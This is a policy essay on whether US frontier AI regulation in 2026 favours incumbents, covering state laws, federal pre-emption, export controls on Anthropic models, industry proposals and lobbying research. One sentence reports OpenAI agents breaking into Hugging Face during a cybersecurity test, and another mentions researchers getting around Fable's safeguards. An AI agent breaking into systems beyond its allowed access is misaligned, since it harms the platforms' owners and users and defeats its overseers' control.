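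In other areas of AI law, the patchwork is a bigger problem for start-ups. Rinehart describes California privacy rules that require businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. The official study estimated that the rules would cover between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses and take each one 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768. Separate rules on automated decisions would add $21,874 to $32,810. If many states adopted their own versions, a start-up selling hiring or lending software across the country could easily spend more on compliance than one that trains a frontier model.

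### Would federal pre-emption favour large firms?

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would pre-empt (override) for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The presidents of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, called the draft a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objects that the Act would replace the states' minimum standards with a federal maximum that states could not exceed.

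This is only partly convincing as a claim about competition between AI developers. The draft has the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws, so it would still exempt smaller firms from the main duties. It would also place a new burden on large developers, because federally licensed auditors would assess whether their safety measures were adequate, while the Illinois audits check compliance with the state's law. A single set of forms would save every large developer some money, and the smallest of them would save proportionally the most.

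If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, large developers would be relieved of a burden that their smaller rivals never had, because the costly state duties apply only to large developers. They would save a little money and, more importantly, be free from outside scrutiny. Bullock says that a moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have put essentially nothing in their place.

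Replacing three state laws with one federal law would also give lobbyists more to win or lose, since a favourable definition would apply nationwide and states could not correct it for three years. A small developer can't easily send lobbyists to several state capitals, so it might benefit from having to lobby only in Washington, though it would still face much richer opponents there.

How much the draft would help start-ups depends on which laws it would override, which is unclear. The Washington Examiner reported that Illinois's law would survive. Some commentators think the draft would override only the three frontier laws, but Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly. According to Trahan's office, it would also override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. Overriding that law would save small developers money if it applies to them.

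The draft exempts laws that apply to businesses in general and what it calls "post-deployment activities", so many state rules on how companies use AI in hiring, lending or health care might remain. In that case, the draft would simplify the rules for five to ten large developers but leave most start-ups with the patchwork of state rules they have now.

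## What has informal US control over model releases meant for competition?

None of the state laws lets an official block a model because it seems dangerous. In June 2026 the federal government did so without a new law, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system that followed de facto licensing, meaning that companies need official permission to release a model in practice, though not by law. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner points out that the public still doesn't know which models the system covers or who has seen its terms. The only developers it is known to have delayed are two incumbents, Anthropic and OpenAI.

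### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The controls were a response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in April. President Trump called off the signing of a first executive order, saying he didn't want to slow innovation. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows 30. At Ball's estimated rate of decline, an AI capability loses about 17 percent of its price in 30 days and 8 percent in 14, far less than it would lose over the draft's 90 days.

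Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to these models. They then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that may use a model before the public does, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

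Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much stricter approach. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the public version of the model, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group of customers. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

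The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal basis is doubtful because customers who send Fable a question receive an answer, not the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

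Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, discussed the problem with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

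OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it started with a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

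Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews at the end of July. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that they briefed a handful of invited companies and told them the framework would stay private. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter).

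Whether this is licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused to take part. The June 12 letter imposed a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos, at least for foreign users. ANI's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick later announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's best models. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But a lawsuit could outlast a new model's lead over its competitors, so a developer might give in to a demand it could have defeated in court.

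### The security case

The government had a serious reason to act. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, explains that models such as Mythos can find hidden flaws in real software and exploit them without human help. If a developer releases such a model to everyone at once, attackers can use it immediately, while a hospital or water company may need weeks to repair its systems. Giving trusted partners early access lets defenders begin repairs before the general release.

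Reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards prompted the June 12 order. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so this doesn't look like a competitor's manoeuvre. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official as saying that the government used export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". An official who fears a wave of cyberattacks might reasonably prefer withdrawing a safe model for a few weeks to leaving a dangerous one on sale.

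The evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the order did little for security and put one company at a disadvantage. The government has not published evidence that would settle the question. Even Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

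Some secrecy is also reasonable, because details of the tests could help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* acknowledges this but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company won approval because its model was safe or because the company had connections in the White House.

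### Why it pays to know the right officials

In *Presidential Regulation*, the legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) use that term for economic rules that a president imposes directly with his own powers, bypassing Congress and usual agency procedures. They find such rules less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary administrative law. Courts tend to defer to presidents on foreign affairs, which makes the rules harder to challenge. The June 2 order fits this description well. The export controls fit it less well because an agency issued them and cited an existing statute, though it did so in a private letter and on national security grounds.

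In an ordinary permit system, applicants know what they have to prove, when to expect an answer and how to appeal. A start-up without contacts in Washington can read the rules and hire a lawyer to enforce them. Under the 2026 system, it has much less to rely on. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, as Tech Policy Press notes, but it can't do the same for a classified test of hacking ability, so it has to ask officials.

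The order also sets no deadline for moving a model from trusted partners to public release. It gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company whose review takes too long can only complain to officials. Companies that know which officials to contact have an advantage, even if every official is honest.

Suppose a Washington office costs $3 million a year and shortens one review a year from 90 days to 30 (the figures are invented). A start-up that spends $8 million a month would save $16 million in salaries and computing, so the office is worth paying for even if the start-up wants no special favours. If a published and enforceable deadline limited reviews to 30 days, the start-up could spend the $3 million on engineers instead.

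A company that can afford a training run of $120 million or more can probably afford that office. It may have more trouble building relationships with officials, which incumbents have had years to do. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements to let the government test their models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that not all frontier companies did. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the August briefing might not know enough about the reviews to volunteer for them.

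Incumbents also have a stake in which officials do the testing. In June the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests models, to stop publishing its results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the center's power. OpenAI may simply have preferred a civilian office that published its work, but it had also dealt with the center for years, and Rogers' study of medical devices suggests that familiarity with a regulator is an advantage in itself. Investors in start-ups also had a voice through David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House and warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

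The choice of trusted partners could affect competition among AI companies' customers. If a large cybersecurity firm gets a new model two weeks before a competing start-up, the start-up may lose business without learning why officials preferred its rival. Conner also imagines a president who holds back one developer's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. Under the present rules, outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

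Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether the government could use reviews to obtain concessions from developers, which would be a form of the rent extraction described earlier. Informal controls are easy to reverse, so a favour won through them is worth less than one written into law. But a company may have to keep pleasing officials to retain it, and a new administration may have different demands.

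### Discretion can hurt an incumbent too

The government acted against Anthropic twice between March and June, even though investors valued the company at $965 billion. This doesn't fit the usual picture of capture, in which officials protect the largest companies. The first time, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could limit its business with federal agencies. That label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems at about the same time.

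Two federal courts have ruled differently on the government's conduct. In August a court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The courts applied different laws, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

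Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this dispute also makes it hard to tell whether the government imposed the export controls because it was worried about safety or because it wanted to crush a company it disliked. Published criteria would have made the two motives easier to distinguish.

Discretion therefore favours the companies officials like, which may not be the largest, but large companies can better survive official hostility. Anthropic kept its other models on sale, paid for lawsuits and got a co-founder into talks with a cabinet secretary. A start-up with one model would have had nothing to sell for 19 days. At $8 million a month, that would have cost it about $5 million, and investors would have wanted to know whether it could happen again.

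### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team make sure these controls work. An independent auditor will assess the controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

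Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the one-page accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

The four measures would be a small expense for any company that trains frontier models, and Illinois will require outside audits of large developers anyway. The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards could matter more to entrants. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did so, the six companies might already have settled the details to suit their existing practices, with no start-ups involved. So far this is only a possibility, and companies that have built frontier models might also write better standards than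 legislators would alone.

### Have the controls affected entrants?

There is no clear public evidence yet that these controls have kept a new developer out of the market or delayed its model. That is weak evidence that they haven't, because neither the government nor the companies have to reveal who took part in a review, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. A start-up that abandoned a model after a bad review would also have little reason to announce it.

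The June order may have helped some of Anthropic's rivals, since customers who wanted its best models had to look elsewhere for 19 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. Start-ups that had built products on Fable probably suffered, though those that could switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed on sale, may have lost little. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built on Fable to expect interruptions and to check whether foreign employees could reach a restricted model through the company's own software.

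To find out whether the system favours incumbents, researchers would need to know how long reviews take for large and small developers and which customers get early access. Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the trusted partners, but the government released none of the documents it found.

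## Are the leading AI companies asking for rules that would hold back rivals?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding rules as well as voluntary ones like the September accord. Most of the safety rules they have proposed for American developers would apply to their own companies and exempt small firms. They have also asked for restrictions on Chinese competitors and for permission to agree with each other on a slower pace of development, either of which could protect their profits more directly.

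### What the companies have proposed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. He added that the rules should not stop small companies and open-source projects. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI instead asked for relief from state AI laws. It also called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that posed security risks.

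OpenAI took up national regulation again in June 2026, when it proposed its own framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the framework for describing how federal law would override state law in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would need. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* reports that in September the company called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills.

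The newsletter writer amuse reports in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that OpenAI's lobbyists also support parts of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The bill's strictest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed private organisation, would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would need a yearly audit.

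Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model it judged too dangerous.

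A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could therefore cover an independent start-up with little revenue, which the main duties in the state laws would not. If an entrant spends $440 million to $1 billion on research computing, as estimated earlier, salaries could take it over the $1 billion limit before it had sold anything. An Anthropic lobbyist told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the company's thresholds, but the magazine thought a handful could.

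By October Anthropic had given some congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to stop it. The danger would have to be imminent and as large as the catastrophic risks defined in California's law, which start at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws. Requiring a judge's approval would probably prevent a repeat of the June order against Fable and Mythos, so Anthropic had its own reasons to want it.

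In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work could catch up. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress.

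On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The newest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, according to the summary in a hostile article, HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A federal agency could also stop a company from training or using a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

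Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The effect on new companies would depend partly on who had to join. Most stockbrokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and a similar rule for AI could require new companies to join an organisation that their competitors had set up.

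### A moat, a cartel or a weak law?

Most critics on the right accuse the leading companies of trying to keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing the race would let these companies cut their spending on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, but would keep the same customers if both spent $10 billion (the figures are invented). Neither can safely cut its spending alone. A limit on both would save each $10 billion a year, while their customers would wait longer for better models. The two developers would still gain if small firms were exempt. The magazine gives the example of Gerard Swope, president of General Electric during the Great Depression, who wanted trade associations to keep prices high and designed his plan to apply only to firms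 with at least 50 employees.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down whenever they liked because their two companies were the frontier. In a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Some smaller companies share this suspicion. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, expects developers with large legal teams to write the rules and then shut others out.

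Critics on the left usually want strict regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Noah (2026) takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, in The New Republic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under Anthropic's draft the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

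Both complaints could be true of the same bill, even though a law too weak to trouble Anthropic would hardly ruin a start-up. A bill can be weak in some places and protect large developers in others. It could leave the public exposed by setting a high bar for blocking a model, and save large developers money by overriding stricter state laws. Under Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, either result could count if it harmed the public and came about through the industry's influence.

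### What the companies say in reply

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that it wants lighter tests for models behind the frontier. The company's own figures partly support him. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, and the threshold in the 2026 framework is five times as high. Anthropic would have had little reason to raise the threshold if it wanted to burden its challengers.

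HotAir quotes a critic who complains that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. On its own, it could apply to a company that had spent as little as $12 million on a training run. But the complaint doesn't mention the framework's financial test, which would exempt such a company unless it was rich in other ways.

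Sacks also accused the companies of wanting a regulatory process that would replace product liability. Amodei rejects this in his November essay, saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

His claim that a slowdown would help challengers is harder to assess. In August he wrote that limiting the best models would hurt frontier companies' business interests. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give these companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Which statement is right depends on which companies the rule slows.

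Suppose developer A finishes a model three months before developer B, and each needs six months with its newest model to build the next one. If only A has to wait three months before using its model for research, both finish their next models at the same time, and A loses its lead. If both have to wait, A stays three months ahead and can sell its current model for nine months instead of six before replacing it. The real effect would be smaller, because both could do some research with older models while waiting.

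The November proposal's effect on competition therefore depends largely on what "significantly more capable" means. If it means more capable than any existing model, the waiting period applies mainly to the leader and helps its rivals catch up. If it means more capable than the same company's previous model, the rule could preserve the leader's advantage. Every frontier developer would have a reason to lobby over that definition.

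Defenders of regulation also point to the accusers' interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, who has opposed Amodei on open-source AI and on China, sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep from Chinese buyers. But some accusers want rules too. Andreessen Horowitz, like the companies it criticises, favours rules that suit its business. Its agenda in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) includes a national transparency standard and protection against catastrophic cyber risks.

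Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, offers a different defence, based on a comparison with food-safety rules. Large restaurant chains probably find these rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has so few developers that losing even one serious challenger could matter.

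### The antitrust exemption

Competing companies that agree to delay a product may break American antitrust law. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a coordinated pause in AI development as a hard case. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for an exemption that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

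Just Security presents the case for an exemption. A company that spends longer testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so both may release models sooner than either thinks wise. As in the invented example of the two developers that overspend on training, neither can slow down alone, but both gain if they slow down together. An agreement could solve this problem, but a safety pact can look much like a cartel from outside. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse.

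A bill to create such an exemption already existed. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with a companion bill in the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one). PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate bill as referred to the Judiciary Committee.

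The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than espionage. It would let any two or more companies share information about serious AI security risks, and agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce those risks. The risks include cyberweapons, biological weapons, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these.

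Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to describe the risk and the planned restriction to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but they would not need approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the action with another purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

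This is a demanding test, and a pact whose real aim was to save money should fail it. But the test concerns the companies' purpose, not the effect on competition. Two developers could agree to hold back a new model because they sincerely feared it, and save billions of dollars as a result.

Other features of the bill would make a harmful agreement hard to detect or challenge. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It bars companies from using the exemption to fix prices, divide up a market or organise a boycott, but as worded, this limit covers only sharing information, not agreements on delay. A delay agreement used for those purposes would still have to pass the exclusive-purpose test. The notice to the Justice Department would be confidential. A start-up that builds products on two developers' models might lose access to the newest ones for six months without learning that the developers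 had agreed to withhold them, which would make it hard to sue.

### Four tests of motive

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can ask how it would behave if it were seeking rent rather than worried about safety. A worried company should be willing to bear costs itself and to exempt new entrants. It should have held its view before that view became profitable, and it should not oppose a rule just because the rule applies only to that company. It is useful to compare Amodei's proposed waiting period with the restrictions on Chinese competitors that both OpenAI and Anthropic have requested.

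**Does the company bear the burden?** Malone News recounts that big Chicago meatpackers supported federal meat inspection around 1900 but wanted taxpayers to pay for it. Anthropic has accepted some limits on its own work. It waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on later ones, a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Freedom Bunker reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its detection of misuse.

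Six weeks is a real sacrifice if rivals are only a few months behind. Slowing down is also harder for a company with large fixed costs. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80 percent of which it can't cancel. The part it can't cancel averages roughly $41 billion a year, however fast its models improve.

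However, the waiting period restricts only the use of a new model for research, so Anthropic could still sell the model to customers. Outsiders also can't check whether the delayed training run would otherwise have started on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the plan to severely hurt profits.

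The restrictions on China cost American AI developers much less. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Most of the cost would fall on Chinese developers and on chip companies such as Nvidia, while American developers might find it easier to buy scarce chips.

**Does it exempt entrants?** The waiting period would exempt developers behind the frontier if Congress defined the frontier as Amodei seems to intend. Restrictions on China would apply equally to small and large Chinese developers. They could also hurt American start-ups that build on Chinese open-weight models, which according to HotAir can be up to 30 times cheaper to run. OpenAI's 2025 suggestion to ban some models threatened those start-ups directly, while Amodei's chip controls would threaten them only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese developers to train good models.

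**Did Anthropic hold this view before it stood to profit from it?** The American Conservative notes that Amodei recommended a testing and auditing system to the Senate in 2023, long before Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026. He didn't support a slowdown then, and he still thinks it would have made little sense with the models of the time. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and after the attack on Hugging Face. By then Anthropic was a market leader preparing to sell shares to the public, so the timing is consistent with either concern about the risks or commercial self-interest.

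Anthropic has supported chip controls for several years. OpenAI made its 2025 request two months after a cheap DeepSeek model drew worldwide attention. The timing is suspicious, but the model was also new evidence of how quickly Chinese developers were catching up.

**Does Anthropic oppose rules that bind only itself?** Anthropic supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers, and asked for more detailed disclosure of safety tests when it endorsed the bill. But it has not offered to observe the full waiting period alone, and Amodei rejects a unilateral halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company that wanted to protect its lead would take the same position, so we can't tell from this whether Anthropic is motivated by safety or by protecting its lead. Unlike SB 53, restrictions on China are aimed only at competitors.

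By these tests, the waiting period looks more like a sincere safety proposal than an attempt to get rid of rivals, though Anthropic has so far taken on only part of the burden it wants the law to impose. The restrictions on China look more like rent seeking, but there is a serious security argument for them. If AI becomes a decisive source of military power, as Amodei expects, a democratic government may want to slow China's progress even if that makes American developers richer.

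### Why sincerity doesn't settle the effect

In Yandle's example, Sunday closing laws would increase bootleggers' sales even if every bootlegger were a devout Baptist. Likewise, Amodei may believe everything he writes about the dangers of AI and still propose a rule that protects Anthropic's profits. A cynical company could also support a rule that saved lives.

A rule's effect on competition depends on its wording and on the other rules in force. Salop and Scheffman's model implies that incumbents gain little from a rule while their customers can switch to cheap Chinese AI models. A safety rule that alone would bring American incumbents almost no benefit might therefore become profitable for them if Congress also restricted those models, even if people sincerely supported the two measures for unrelated reasons.

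Companies also influence which sincere ideas reach Congress, so proposals can favour incumbents even if nobody involved is lying. For example, Anthropic's lobbyists are unlikely to help a safety researcher whose preferred rule would bankrupt the company, while a researcher whose rule suits it may find that a draft bill is already circulating.

A company's sincerity can still help predict what it will give up when others object. After critics attacked Anthropic's draft bill for overriding state laws, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to revise that part in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That approach would give up much of the relief from state rules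 that a rent-seeking company would want to keep.

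## Has lobbying made AI rules stricter or weaker?

Industry lobbying has mostly made AI bills weaker than their first drafts. California and New York both passed their frontier AI laws only after legislators agreed to reduce fines and narrow reporting duties. Some of the changes that opponents won also exempted more small companies, the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts.

### What researchers have found

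Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered in AI. In 15 interviews they picked agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. For example, a company might tell officials that regulation would let China win the AI race, or publish a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers later use as a starting point. Interviewees picked direct advocacy in 13 interviews and donations in only four.

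Most of these experts feared weak rules, and only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition. A think-tank economist said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A think-tank executive thought AI companies weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business. The executive's reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026.

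Most of the experts also didn't think US AI policy had already been captured, though the US had very little AI policy in early 2024. The researchers found their interviewees through lists, web searches and referrals, so the results describe the views of a small policy community and can't be read like a poll.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most common type was evading existing law, for instance by ignoring privacy rules or interpreting them conveniently.

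The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Researchers collected 25 of the 100 articles because they dealt with regulation and capture, and lobbying appeared in 40 percent of these. It appeared in only 3 percent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no label in common until they discussed it.

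Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count includes instances of companies breaking copyright law or hyping a product, even if no rule changed as a result. Wei and colleagues use a definition of capture that requires a harmful policy outcome. Under that definition, many of these instances would be misconduct or attempted influence rather than capture.

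Thomas Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, in *AI & Society*, explains why AI might be especially prone to capture. As Dickinson summarises the paper, the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Capture could make the rules weaker or stricter. A company could persuade a less informed regulator that a safety test is unnecessary, or that the only reliable test is the expensive one the company already runs.

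The knowledge gap raises the worry that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this by using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

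Businesses therefore don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with evidence, at least in public comments. But trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies. The study can't show which comments changed a rule, and it leaves out private meetings and what happens in legislatures, where most of the fights over frontier AI have taken place.

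### California's two bills

In July 2024, Anthropic sent a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, asking for major changes to the bill. It wanted legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division and limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made much of this change in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

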